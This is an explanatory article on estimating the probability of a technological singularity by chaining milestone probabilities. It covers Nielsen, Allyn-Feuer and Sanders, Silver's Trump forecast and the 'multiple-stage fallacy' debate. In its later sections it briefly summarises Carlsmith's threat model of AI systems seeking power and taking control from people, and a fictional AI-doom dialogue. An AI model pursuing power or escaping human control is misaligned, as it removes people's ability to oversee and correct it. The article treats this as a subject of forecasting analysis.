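# The singularity as a chain of uncertain milestones: probability, dependence and timing

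## Treating the singularity as a chain of events

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines more capable than people begin to drive technical progress, and the world changes too quickly for earlier expectations to remain useful. Writers have argued for decades over whether and when it will happen. One way to estimate its probability is to break it into the developments it would need, estimate the probability of each, and multiply. The result can be much smaller than any of the individual probabilities. Some forecasters consider this a good reason to doubt that the singularity will happen, while others suspect that the method is flawed.

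### What the word means

The statistician I. J. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, and Good called the resulting runaway improvement an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, was concerned with how this runaway improvement would affect human affairs. He defined the singularity as the moment when people have to discard their old models of the world because "a new reality rules", and he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after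 2030. He thought that without such intelligence, technology would bring a glut of riches but no singularity.

Some company leaders now use the word more loosely. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast in July 2026 that "we're now, like, in the singularity", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). That October, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar claim to economists and bankers in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (2026). He was talking about AI speeding up science as a whole. Several researchers had already disagreed with Altman. *AI singularity explained*, by the journalist Harsh Shivam, quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's objection that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity", and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that current systems show only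 the "first stirrings" of machines improving themselves. The dispute is partly about evidence and partly about what counts as the singularity. Someone who counts faster science is estimating a different event, and one that is easier to reach, than someone who means Good's runaway.

Chain estimates mostly concern something close to Vinge's event, which we will call a "singularity-like transition". This is a rapid transformation of the world by machines more capable than people, after which earlier expectations no longer hold. A necessary milestone is a development that must happen for the transition to occur.

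The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, presented the milestones as premises of an argument. He defined "AI" as a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" as one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" as one that exceeds the most intelligent human by as much as that human exceeds a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI, that if there is AI there will be AI+, and that if there is AI+ there will be AI++. He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the other two, and made an exception for "defeaters" such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop the research. An opponent can see from this layout which premise to deny. But many people find each premise likely without being certain of any, and they cannot tell from the layout alone how confident to be in the conclusion.

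### Conjunctions, conditions and dates

A conjunction is the event that all of several things happen, and a disjunction is the event that at least one of them does. Conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened. The chain rule uses it to find the probability of a conjunction:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

An example with invented numbers shows why this works. Out of 1,000 equally likely futures, A happens in 600, B happens in 300 of those 600, and C happens in 240 of those 300. All three therefore happen in 240 futures, or 24%. The rule gives the same answer, 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24.

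Multiplying the unconditional probabilities of two events gives the right answer only if the events are independent, meaning that learning that one happened does not change the probability of the other. Suppose that B also happens in 50 of the futures without A, so that it happens in 350 altogether. Its probability is then 35% on its own but 50% given A. Multiplying 0.6 by 0.35 gives 21% for A and B together, but both happen in 30% of the futures.

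A conjunction is never more probable than its least probable member, whether or not the events are independent. Any future in which A, B and C all happen is also one in which each of them happens, so all three together cannot be more probable than any one alone. A person who gives human-level machine intelligence a 20% chance therefore cannot consistently give more than 20% to a transition that requires it. The conjunction can also be much less probable than its least probable member, even when every step seems likely. If each of ten steps is 90% likely given the ones before it, the probability that all ten happen is about 35%.

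These probabilities also need a date. Someone can accept that an event is unlikely by 2040 but reject the claim that it is unlikely ever to happen. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but he put its probability before 2100 at over one-half. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening in each year that it has not yet happened. The probability that it happens is about 18% within ten years and 87% within a hundred, and approaches 100% over longer periods.

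A missed deadline is evidence mainly against the predicted date. No ultraintelligent machine appeared by 2000, which counts against Good's timetable but much less against the mechanism he described. Vinge tried to describe what would happen if the singularity never came. If brains did far more computing than most researchers supposed, or if machines could not think at all, he expected hardware performance to begin levelling off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the design work that kept it rising. Some hardware would be very powerful, but there would be no runaway growth in intelligence.

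When a chain of events has a single deadline, a delay in one step leaves less time for the rest. If A arrives in the ninety-fifth year of a century, B and C have five years left. The probability of B given A therefore has to account for both whether B follows at all and whether it follows soon enough, and a forecaster can easily overlook one of them.

### A three-step estimate

In January 2011, the year his book *Reinventing Discovery* was due to appear, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, applied the chain rule to Vinge's idea in a blog post. His event A is that people build computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years. B is that those computers rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence until they far exceed human beings. C is that this transforms the world enormously, and C is the singularity.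 He took it that C can happen only if B does, and B only if A does. C therefore already contains A and B, and the chain rule shortens to:

P(C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given B)

Nielsen asked what range of values a reasonable person might defend for each factor, first at the extremes and then for someone more moderate. He did not argue for particular values.

| | Widest range | Moderate range |
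|---|---|---|
| P(A) | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| P(B given A) | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| P(C given B) | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| P(C) | 0.2% to just over 70% | about 1% to 50% |

The ranges stop short of 0 and 1 because psychologists have found that people tend to be overconfident. Nielsen cited a 1960 experiment in which people who said they were completely certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time. He argued that nobody yet understood brains or machine intelligence well, so anyone who put A at 0.01 was claiming a deep insight that nobody had. He thought 0.99 was also too confident because it left no room for an unknown bottleneck, or for the chance of at least a few percent that civilisation would suffer a major setback within the century.

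One reader worried that this reasoning would give a respectable probability to any claim about which people know little, such as a teacup in the sky. Nielsen answered with the example of a teapot in orbit around Saturn. Few spacecraft have gone there, engineers control their weight very tightly, and they would notice a stowaway teapot whenever the craft adjusted its course. This knowledge justifies giving the teapot a very low probability, and Nielsen saw no comparable body of knowledge against machine intelligence.

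A person reaches 0.2% only by taking the most pessimistic position at all three steps. Someone who gives A only 0.1 but gives the other two 0.5 each arrives at 2.5% (again an illustration). Nielsen thought the floor of 0.2% took considerable effort to defend, and that even at that figure the singularity was "edging into the realm of a serious possibility". A less extreme sceptic would arrive at a few percent or more, which Nielsen considered high for such a remarkable event. He concluded that people should take the singularity seriously unless they have a carefully argued reason why it will not happen.

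The method does not by itself favour sceptics. Nielsen multiplied probabilities to argue against dismissing the idea, while Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders multiplied the probabilities of ten steps in 2023 to argue for a very low overall probability.

The best objection in the comments under the post was about the number of steps. An anonymous reader proposed adding one between B and C, such as the machines caring about the physical world at all. Nielsen replied that an extra step changes nothing, because if C requires it, the two new conditional probabilities must multiply to the old P(C given B). The reader accepted the algebra but pointed out that a person following Nielsen's habits would give each new factor a range of 0.2 to 0.9. The product would then range from 0.04 to 0.81, so adding the step would lower the bottom of the range to a fifth of its old value.

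They were both right, because the algebra constrains a consistent forecaster and the reader was describing what people tend to do. In the reader's own example, anyone who gives A at least a 10% chance and splits it into three equally likely sub-steps has to give each sub-step at least 46%. Nielsen used the same kind of check in the other direction. If four further steps, each with a probability of 0.5, separated building an intelligent computer from letting it run freely, there would be a chance of more than 93% that its makers keep it locked away. He thought that absurd given how quickly most technologies spread, and concluded that the 0.5s must be wrong. A range of "reasonable" values for one step therefore means little until the forecaster has checked what it implies for several steps together.

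### Where forecasters part

The short formula holds only if every step is necessary, and Vinge's essay gives reason to doubt that. Vinge listed four ways to reach superhuman intelligence: computers, large networks together with their users, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human mind. He counted this variety as a reason for confidence. The last two do not require a computer that matches a person unaided. If any of the four would be enough, superhuman intelligence is at least as probable as the most probable of them, and a product that includes A gives the probability of only one route. Another of Nielsen's readers thought B might be unnecessary. On this view, machines of human ability could transform the world because their owners could copy them like software, without educating each copy, and run them faster than any person thinks.

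Forecasters also disagree about how strongly the steps depend on one another. Nielsen allowed for a collapse of civilisation when he set his range for A, and noted that one could still happen between A and the later steps. Other causes, such as a surge of investment, might instead bring several milestones closer at once. When reaching one milestone makes the next more likely, a forecaster who estimates each step as if the earlier ones had not happened, then multiplies the estimates, will get too low a probability for the whole chain.

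It is also unclear whether people can estimate the probabilities. One commenter suggested asking someone directly for the probability of an event, asking separately for the conditional probabilities of its steps, and checking whether the two answers agree. He bet that they would not. If people are reluctant to give probabilities as high as 97% or 99%, each added step lowers the overall probability further. This worry is part of what the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky later called the "multiple-stage fallacy".

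The product also doesn't measure the gaps between milestones. Vinge imagined the post-human era beginning within a month or two of the first superhuman machine, perhaps within a day or two, while Chalmers allowed decades for each step after the first. Two forecasters could agree on 24% for the whole chain by 2100 and still disagree about whether the milestones would arrive together or forty years apart. Those who expect long gaps think people would have time to adapt their laws, firms and habits after each milestone. If they are right, every milestone could happen without the abrupt break that the word "singularity" implies.

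## The case that a long chain makes the transition unlikely

The blogger Alexander Kruel (2011), in *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?*, argued that the different routes to an intelligence explosion share requirements, which anyone who counts only the routes will overlook. He was replying to many of the people who worried about advanced AI at the time, who argued that an intelligence explosion was likely because it could start in many different ways. Vinge had reasoned similarly when he counted four routes to superhuman intelligence.

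Kruel's example was a prediction that Mary will buy something at the supermarket. She might go because she is hungry, because she is thirsty or because she needs a coffee machine, and any one of these reasons is enough. But she also has to have money, and the shop has to be open. Kruel added that he did not even know whether Mary was a human or a dog. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each of the three reasons independently has a 50% chance of applying, there is an 87.5% chance that Mary has at least one reason to shop. If there is also, independently, a 90% chance that she has money and an 80% chance that the shop is open, the probability that she buys something is 63%. More reasons to shop could not raise this above 72%, the probability that she has money and the shop is open.

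Kruel thought phrases such as "explosive recursive self-improvement", the runaway process Good described, hide many requirements of this kind. In a longer post, *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, he listed five. Fast self-improvement has to be logically possible, physically possible and economically feasible. It has to be the default result of building a generally intelligent machine, and people have to develop such a machine quickly. He illustrated the economic requirement with antimatter. Half a gram would match the explosive force of the Hiroshima bomb, and making it is physically possible, but he cited an estimate that production would take two billion years.

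The first three of these five requirements count as one risk. Anything economically feasible is also physically and logically possible, so the three together are exactly as probable as economic feasibility alone. Kruel also gave no probabilities, so his list shows where an intelligence explosion could fail but not how likely it is to fail.

He quoted Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had discussed the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with risks from AI, with its donor Jaan Tallinn that June. Karnofsky thought the institute's work would be useful only if many questionable things were all true, but he granted that anyone can rephrase a prediction so that it "sounds like the product of indefinitely many conjunctions". As Nielsen had pointed out that January, splitting an event into more steps doesn't change its probability. A long list of requirements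 is therefore a weak argument until someone shows that several of them are in real doubt.

### An estimate with ten steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, tried to show with numbers that a long chain makes the transition unlikely. They wrote the paper for an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation. One contest question was how likely people are to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 1 January 2043, and the judges' own answers ranged from about 10% to about 45%. Ari Allyn-Feuer managed AI products at the drug company GSK. Ted Sanders worked at OpenAI, had a doctorate in applied physics on possible successors to the transistor, and had placed highly in several forecasting competitions. They suspected from the start that the answer was below 10%, but were surprised by how far below 10% their estimate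 was.

The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called this "transformative AGI" and took it to require that the machines exist and work at scale by the deadline. They set the human cost at $25 an hour, and the AI had to stay within that limit after counting computing, a share of the training cost and a robot body for any job that needs one. About 90% of the world's workers earn less than $25 an hour. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders chose a generous figure so that the result wouldn't depend on a technicality.

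Much progress would fall short of this definition. Vehicles that put every driver out of work would not meet it, nor would machines that cheaply did half of all human work. Conversational machines as intelligent as people would also fall short if they needed enormous computing resources, even if they advised governments and wrote bestsellers.

This makes transformative AGI a different event from Vinge's singularity. One superhuman machine that cost a million dollars an hour might start a singularity-like transition, but it would not be transformative AGI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders recognised that cost would not matter if a superintelligent machine needed to do something catastrophic only once, but they assumed that the judges were more concerned with machines doing ordinary work in bulk. Someone could therefore accept their estimate and still expect superhuman machines before 2043.

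They divided the event into ten steps and estimated the probability of each one given the steps before it.

| Step | Probability by 2043 | Product so far (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI learns faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | 1.1% |
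| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Depression does not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

They admitted that some of these numbers are little more than considered guesses. For the algorithms, they looked at tasks that had resisted years of work by 2023, including walking, driving, radiology and simulating a worm with only 302 neurons. They argued that if a driver's job was this hard to automate, a summer-camp counsellor's would be harder. They weighed this against the rapid invention of new kinds of neural network and settled on 60%. For robots, they calculated that a body lasting 20,000 hours could cost about $200,000, and that the world might need 40 million of them a year. Manufacturers were already discussing prices in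 that range, but not production anywhere near 40 million a year.

### How the running cost came to 16%

The cost step lowers the product more than any other. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders started with the human brain because it is the only existing example of general intelligence. Ajeya Cotra, who had studied how much computing it would take to train human-level AI, estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations per second. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought this was far too low. They multiplied it by roughly 1,000 because researchers in a recent experiment had needed about 1,000 artificial neurons to imitate a single real one. They multiplied it by another 100 because Cotra counted only the moments when a neuron's connections fire, about once a second. A neuron can fire about 100 times a second, and they argued that determining whether to fire is itself computation. Their estimate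 was therefore 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second.

Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, did about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, and they assumed it would cost $2.50 an hour at scale. At that price, a machine that needed as much computing as the brain would cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour. They concluded that the cost had to fall by a factor of about 100,000.

They expected better chips to provide no more than about two of the five. Nvidia's chips had been delivering about 27% more computing per dollar each year. Fifteen years at that rate would bring a gain of about 38 times and leave five years before the deadline to manufacture the chips. Chipmakers were forecasting slower progress. Even free chips would also need electricity, and physics limits how far a transistor's energy use can fall. They gave a tenfold gain in computing per dollar a 50% chance, a hundredfold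 gain 40%, a thousandfold gain 6%, a gain of ten thousandfold or more 2%, and no gain at all 2%.

The remaining savings would have to come from AI that needs far less computing than a brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders saw good arguments in both directions. Engineers rarely match the efficiency of evolved systems at the first attempt, but an AI in a call centre wouldn't have to run a sense of smell or a sex drive, as a human employee's brain does. They concluded that nobody knew, and assigned a 10% chance to each of ten bands. The bands rise by factors of ten, from a hundred-thousandth of the brain's computing or less to 100,000 times as much or more.

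If chips improve tenfold, only the lowest band is cheap enough. If they improve a hundredfold, the lowest two bands are, and each further factor of ten adds another band. The probabilities add up as follows:

0.50 × 10% + 0.40 × 20% + 0.06 × 30% + 0.02 × 40% = 15.6%

This sum leaves out combinations in which computing alone costs almost exactly $25 an hour, because training and robots must fit under the same limit. Including them would raise the step to about 25% (own calculation). Using Cotra's estimate for the brain instead, with the bands otherwise unchanged, raises the cost step much more, to about 66%. The product of all ten steps then rises to only 1.6%, although the step for chips and power should rise too, since AI that needs less computing also needs fewer chips.

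### Learning, chips and war

The chain includes a step about learning because the forecast has a deadline. People acquire most skills by trying something, seeing the result and trying again. A faster processor does little to speed this up when the result comes from the physical world. An AI chef that adjusts its technique after every soufflé has to wait as long as a person would for each one to bake. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that people need 20 to 30 years of such learning to do complex, valuable work. They expected hardware powerful enough for human-scale AI only shortly before 2043. If that AI learned at a human pace, it wouldn't be able to work as a chemist or lawyer until about 2073.

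They saw several ways around this. Developers could build realistic simulations of the tasks, record enormous numbers of people at work, or have many machines practise at once and pool what they learn, though machines practising at the same time would all start with the same flawed method. One or more of these approaches would have to succeed across nearly every kind of job within a few years, and they thought even a 40% chance of that might be too high.

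For chips and power, they asked what AGI would need to do a tenth of the world's work, or about a trillion hours a year. That depends on how much computing each machine needs, so they considered seven equally likely requirements. At the low end, the world would need fewer than 100,000 silicon wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips, and less than one gigawatt of electricity. At the high end, it would need more than a billion wafers and over 10,000 gigawatts, about twenty times what the United States generates. They gave each of the two smallest requirements a 98% chance of being met, the next three 86%, 34% and 3%, and the two largest less than 1% each. The average across all seven is 46%.

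The world made about two million of the most advanced wafers in 2022, and a new factory takes three to five years to build. The chip shortage that began in 2020 cost carmakers an estimated $210 billion in revenue in 2021, yet chipmakers needed more than three years to catch up with demand from a fairly small part of their market. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders inferred that even a huge financial reward can't get factories built quickly.

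They also allow for dependence in this step. They put the chance of making enough wafers at 51% and the chance of building enough power plants at 57%. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 29%. But AI that needs few chips also needs little electricity, so the two tend to succeed or fail together, which raises the chance of both to 46%.

They thought progress towards AGI would itself make war more likely, which lowered their estimate of the chance that war would not derail it. A government that saw a rival about to replace human labour might attack while it still could. In a world on track for transformative AGI, they estimated a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042, mostly because China might invade Taiwan, where nearly all the most advanced chips were made. They gave such a war a 75% chance of delaying transformative AGI past the deadline. The chance of derailment by war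 is therefore 30%, which leaves a 70% chance of avoiding it.

### How much the result changes

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invited readers to substitute their own numbers and predicted that readers would struggle to reach even 10%. A few substitutions support that prediction.

| Change to the estimates | Result (own calculation) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Running costs certain to fall far enough | 2.5% |
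| Algorithms and learning certain, and no derailments | 4.4% |
| All five technical steps succeed or fail together, at 16% | 6.0% |
| Robots, chips and power certain, and running costs at 80% | 7.2% |
| All five technical steps doubled, up to a maximum of 100%, and no delay from regulation or AI | 14% |
| All five technical steps certain | 38% |

No single step is responsible for the low result. A forecaster who rejects the argument about brains and chips, and is sure that AGI will be cheap to run, still gets only 2.5%. With ten equally likely steps, a forecaster would have to give each one about 79% to reach 10%, and about 92% to reach 45%, the top of the judges' range. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimates are equivalent to ten steps at about 58% each.

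The 38% in the last row is too low for anyone who expects the technical steps to succeed early. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that if transformative AGI came by 2043, it would probably come in the last five years of that period, so a delay of a few years would often be enough to miss the deadline. They told readers who expected it within five or ten years to reduce the chances of derailment substantially. A war in 2038, for example, can't delay AGI that arrived in 2031. A person who is confident about the first five steps therefore has reason to be more confident about the last five.

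### The authors' defence

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raised the main objection themselves. They warned that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and asked whether theirs was a trick. They said it could be one if a forecaster left out parallel paths to the same result, or multiplied unconditional probabilities and presented them as conditional. They believed they had made neither mistake, though critics have disputed this on both counts.

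They said they had kept the steps general to allow for parallel paths. Any suitable algorithms would satisfy the first step, and the step about robots allows for the possibility that AGI could transform the world without them. Readers who considered a step unnecessary could set it to 100%. The one specific technology they insisted on was the silicon transistor, and they put the chance of avoiding it at 0.3%, the product of three estimates. They gave a better device a 20% chance of being ready for mass production by about 2035, then a 5% chance of being more than ten times better, and a 30% chance of reaching global scale in time.

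They pointed out that their estimates changed a great deal once they assumed that the earlier steps had succeeded. Some rose and others fell. They would have given a much lower chance to a vast expansion of chip factories and power plants in a world that was not close to AGI. But they also expected AGI to provoke regulation and war and to help people engineer pandemics, which would make some later steps harder.

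They also had to explain why AI that fell short of their definition wouldn't quickly remove the remaining obstacles. Their main evidence was historical. Steam engines made it cheaper to mine the coal that powered them, and computers helped engineers design better computers, but neither led to explosive growth. They argued that a shortage of intelligent workers didn't limit research in 2023, since companies could have hired millions of intelligent people who were working on other things. An AGI that cost as much as a person would therefore change little, while one that cost much less would already be close to transformative AGI. The estimate may depend more on this assumption than on any other. If expensive or uneven AI can greatly speed up research, then algorithms, running costs and robots would all improve together, and several of the ten numbers are too low.

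Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also argued that 0.4% is less extreme than it looks. Someone who knows only that a twenty-sided die is weighted should start with about a 5% chance of rolling a 20, even though "a 20 or not a 20" sounds like an even bet. They listed twenty ways for the world to miss transformative AGI by 2043 and two ways to achieve it, which suggests a starting point of 9%. But they conceded that a list of two failures and twenty successes would suggest 91%. The starting point depends on how finely each side is divided, so it gives no independent support to a low estimate. Karnofsky had made much the same point about conjunctions.

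Their best evidence that the method can produce a high probability is their estimate for 2100. They raised the probability of inventing the algorithms to 85%, of low enough running costs to 75%, of the necessary robots to 90%, and of enough chips and power to 99%. They removed the step about fast learning, because an AGI invented in 2060 or 2070 could learn at a human pace and still be ready in time. The chances of avoiding each kind of derailment rose to between 90% and 98%, since the world could lose decades to a war or a depression and still meet the deadline. The product was 41%, about a hundred times the figure for 2043. They thought transformative AGI was possible and would probably arrive eventually, and they expected "stunning advancements" in AI before 2043 even without it.

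## The case that splitting an event into stages makes it look too unlikely

The best-known case of a chain giving too low a probability is Nate Silver's forecast of Donald Trump's chances of becoming the Republican candidate for president. In August 2015 Silver, a statistician who edited the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, listed six things Trump would have to do: last through a crowded early field, withstand closer scrutiny, do well in the first votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, outlast rivals as they dropped out, collect enough delegates, and get through the party's endgame. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each stage, and six 50% chances multiply to about 2%.

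By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures for the last two implied a 25% chance of the nomination, which Trump went on to win. Prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability, put the chance at about 75%.

Silver had raised his estimate only slowly. The *Fortune* journalist David Z. Morris (2016) recalled that it was still 12% or 13% in January. Silver later admitted that the early forecasts had not come from a statistical model, according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER: Why I 'screwed up' on Donald Trump*. *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) quotes his view that 2% or 5% was too low but that 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate". *Did data journalism lose* (2016), published by the Princeton Election Consortium, a rival forecasting site, was harsher. It argued that the theory of six stages had committed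 FiveThirtyEight to a wrong path, and that by early February the nomination was "near-inevitable".

Trump's victory doesn't by itself refute a forecast of 2%, because unlikely things sometimes happen. The gap between 25% and 75% is better evidence against it, because it concerns what Silver should have expected once Trump had passed four stages. But that gap explains only part of the error. If Silver had kept 50% for each of the first four stages and used the market's 75% for the last two together, he would have reached 4.7% (own calculation). To reach 12%, he would also have had to give each of the first four about 63%. Traders in March also knew more than that Trump had survived, since they could see how large his victories had been and which rivals were left.

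### Three ways to go wrong

Eliezer Yudkowsky used Silver's forecast to explain what he called the "multiple-stage fallacy". He objected that a person can make almost any event look unlikely, including one that goes on to happen, by listing stages and multiplying their probabilities. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Jeff Kaufman quotes Yudkowsky's account of the errors and replies to it point by point.

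One error is to multiply unconditional probabilities. Yudkowsky suspected that when Silver thought about the spring delegate count, he pictured Trump as he seemed in August rather than a Trump who had already won the early votes. Yudkowsky objected to the idea that a candidate who had passed four stages would still have no better than an even chance at each of the next two, though he did not think Silver's 2% was necessarily wrong as an advance forecast. He added that even people who know they should use conditional probabilities find it hard to do, because imagining a surprise changes their beliefs much less than seeing one.

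One commenter in a later discussion gave the example of a jar of jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue, with each colour equally likely. Someone who multiplies one-third by itself a hundred times will conclude that drawing a hundred blue beans is almost impossible. The actual probability is one-third, because if the first bean is blue, the rest are certain to be blue.

Forecasters also go wrong by refusing to give high conditional probabilities. A market price of about 75% meant something like an 80% chance that Trump would collect enough delegates and a 90% chance that the convention would then nominate him. Yudkowsky pointed out that these numbers would have sounded overconfident without a market to back them, especially to readers of the research on overconfidence. A forecaster who never gives a step more than 80% will give any ten-step event at most 11%.

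A fictional dialogue from 2025 takes this further. Doomimir, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, argues that perhaps two dozen things will change between the time when people can still correct an AI and the time when they can't. He does not believe anyone could prepare for all of them on the first attempt. Simplicia asks whether he is committing the multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose the correct probability of some claim is 0.9, and an opponent splits it into 24 sub-claims. Anyone who gives each sub-claim 0.95 and treats them as independent gets 0.95²⁴, or about 0.29. To recover 0.9, they would have to give each one about 0.996, and few people would assign a probability that high 24 times.

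Simplicia's other example is a machine that makes pictures people enjoy. Such machines exist, partly because the abilities they need are not independent, though a sceptic could have argued that nobody could get hands, birds and colour combinations all right at once. A reader objected that nobody did get them all right at once. The early picture generators were terrible, and developers could improve them gradually because a bad picture does no great harm. Doomimir was worried about a problem that allows no second attempt, so the example supports Simplicia's point about dependence but doesn't address his worry.

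The anonymous reader who wanted to add a step to Nielsen's argument about the singularity had noticed the reluctance to give high probabilities five years before Yudkowsky wrote about it. The reader then wrote out a chain of nine steps, including suitable software, powerful enough hardware, somebody with the permission and motive to combine them, and freedom from copyright restrictions that might stop an AI from rewriting itself. None of these is absurd. The reader noted that the ancient Greeks built a steam engine and had the other parts for a steamship, but never combined them. If a sceptic may give every step 10%, as Nielsen had allowed for his own first two steps, the probability of all nine is one in a billion (own calculation).

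Nielsen applied the same consistency check and objected that this chain implied a 99% chance that nobody would get a working AI design running. He had tried splitting his own first step in several ways and could never get its probability far below 10% without using an implausible number. The reader replied that the same test should apply to Nielsen's three steps.

Another of Nielsen's readers explained why small errors matter in a long chain. Random errors would partly cancel, because some estimates would be too high and others too low, but errors that all go in the same direction accumulate. A forecaster who sets each of ten probabilities 10% below its correct value ends up with about 35% of the correct overall figure (own calculation).

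The remaining error Yudkowsky describes is ignoring other routes to the same outcome. If a candidate can win without passing one of the stages, its probability should not be multiplied with the others. Yudkowsky thought this error had played no critical part in Silver's forecast, but he had often seen it elsewhere. He also warned that a sceptic with a motive will be tempted to list more stages. He recommended against using the method at all, since even Silver had failed with it.

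### Whether it is a fallacy

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes coined the term "multiple stage fallacy fallacy" for the mistaken belief that the chain rule is false. The rule holds for any number of stages. Byrnes agreed with Yudkowsky that people misuse it, either by treating optional stages as required or by failing to imagine a world in which the earlier stages have happened. He thought many people remembered the name "multiple stage fallacy" but had forgotten which errors it refers to.

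Byrnes also gave an example in which past events should make a forecaster less hopeful. Suppose a team building an AI notices a problem only after it occurs and then fixes it, and the same happens with a second and a third. This record shows that the team doesn't see problems coming, so a forecaster should lower the probability that it will prevent a fourth before it occurs. Conditioning on earlier events can therefore lower a later probability as well as raise it. Pointing out that a forecaster "forgot to condition" doesn't establish whether the estimate was too low or too high.

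Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's estimate for cryonics an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Cryonics is the freezing of people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them, and Kaufman had listed everything that would have to go right. He replied that his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote in his post explained. For example, he had estimated the chance of his cryonics company going out of business on the assumption that society had not already collapsed. He had thought it unlikely that running a simulation of his brain would cost too much, because a world able to make one would probably have very cheap computers. He had also considered other routes, such as reviving the frozen body itself, but he gave this a chance of less than 0.1% because the chemicals that protect the body from ice are so toxic.

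He conceded that it is hard to imagine being in a world where several surprising things have happened, and that people should therefore trust such estimates less. But he denied being a motivated sceptic. He had wanted cryonics to work, and before calculating the probability, he had decided how high it would have to be for him to sign up.

Kaufman also defended the method in general. Companies routinely estimate how many people will complete a process by estimating the share who get through each step, which he said works much better than guessing the total. That example is less helpful for the singularity because a company can count the customers who reached the payment page and see how many of them paid. Its figures are automatically conditional and rest on many cases, while there are no past cases of human-level AI from which to estimate the later steps. His more persuasive point was that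 Yudkowsky had announced a fallacy based on two examples, of which only Silver's had a known outcome. When the subject came up again in 2023, Kaufman could add only a few more uses of the method, including one by forecasters in a large prediction project, and he still thought there were too few to judge it by.

A blogger called AronT believed that multiplying the probabilities of stages does give systematically low answers, but thought that most people blamed the wrong error. They emphasised the neglect of other routes to the outcome, which AronT considered a small problem in most real cases. AronT's main example was the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's report on whether AI will take power from people by 2070. In AronT's summary, the report's argument has five conditions: people can build AGI in time, they have enough incentive to do so, making it pursue the goals they intend is hard, they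 use it in situations that lead it to seek power, and this ends in a takeover. AronT thought most of the probability lay in worlds where all five hold, though a catastrophe could in theory happen without some of them. For example, people might lose control to a large network of systems that are each well behaved.

AronT put more weight on the difficulty of conditioning. A person's estimates for different stages come from the same general beliefs, such as how often technology advances in sudden jumps or how strongly people respond to incentives. When they imagine that an early stage they thought unlikely has happened, they change that one fact but keep the general belief that led to the wrong forecast. AronT looked at the estimates of several people who had reviewed Carlsmith's report and found that those who gave a high probability to one premise tended to give high probabilities to others.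 AronT told readers to put almost no trust in this calculation. The pattern is also evidence about how reviewers think, since people with a common outlook could give similar answers about unrelated premises.

Disagreement makes the problem worse. People usually estimate such chains because someone else thinks the outcome is likely. If the early stages happen, that person has predicted better than the sceptic, who should move towards their view even without understanding it. AronT compared this to a trader who loses money betting against the market on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday. On Thursday the trader should hesitate to bet against it on Boeing, however good the argument seems.

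This explanation fits Silver's forecast better than the neglect of other routes does, and it accounts for how careful forecasters can follow the rule and still go wrong. But AronT, too, had seen no good evidence that the method gives low answers in practice. One reader imagined a skilled forecaster with a 90% chance of not underestimating the first of six stages, falling to 80%, 70%, 60%, 55% and 50% for the later ones because longer sets of conditions are harder to imagine. The chance of getting through all six without an underestimate is then only 8%. The reader concluded that anyone who multiplies six or more stages and gets a tiny number has almost certainly gone badly wrong, and named Allyn-Feuer and Sanders as an example. But the reader got this 8% by the same method, multiplying six guessed probabilities, and ignored the chance that an overestimate at one stage makes up for an underestimate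 at another.

### Objections to the ten-step forecast

Several readers accused Allyn-Feuer and Sanders of the fallacy when they posted their ten-step estimate of a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043 on an online forum. Sanders replied to many of these readers and thanked those who identified particular steps as wrong.

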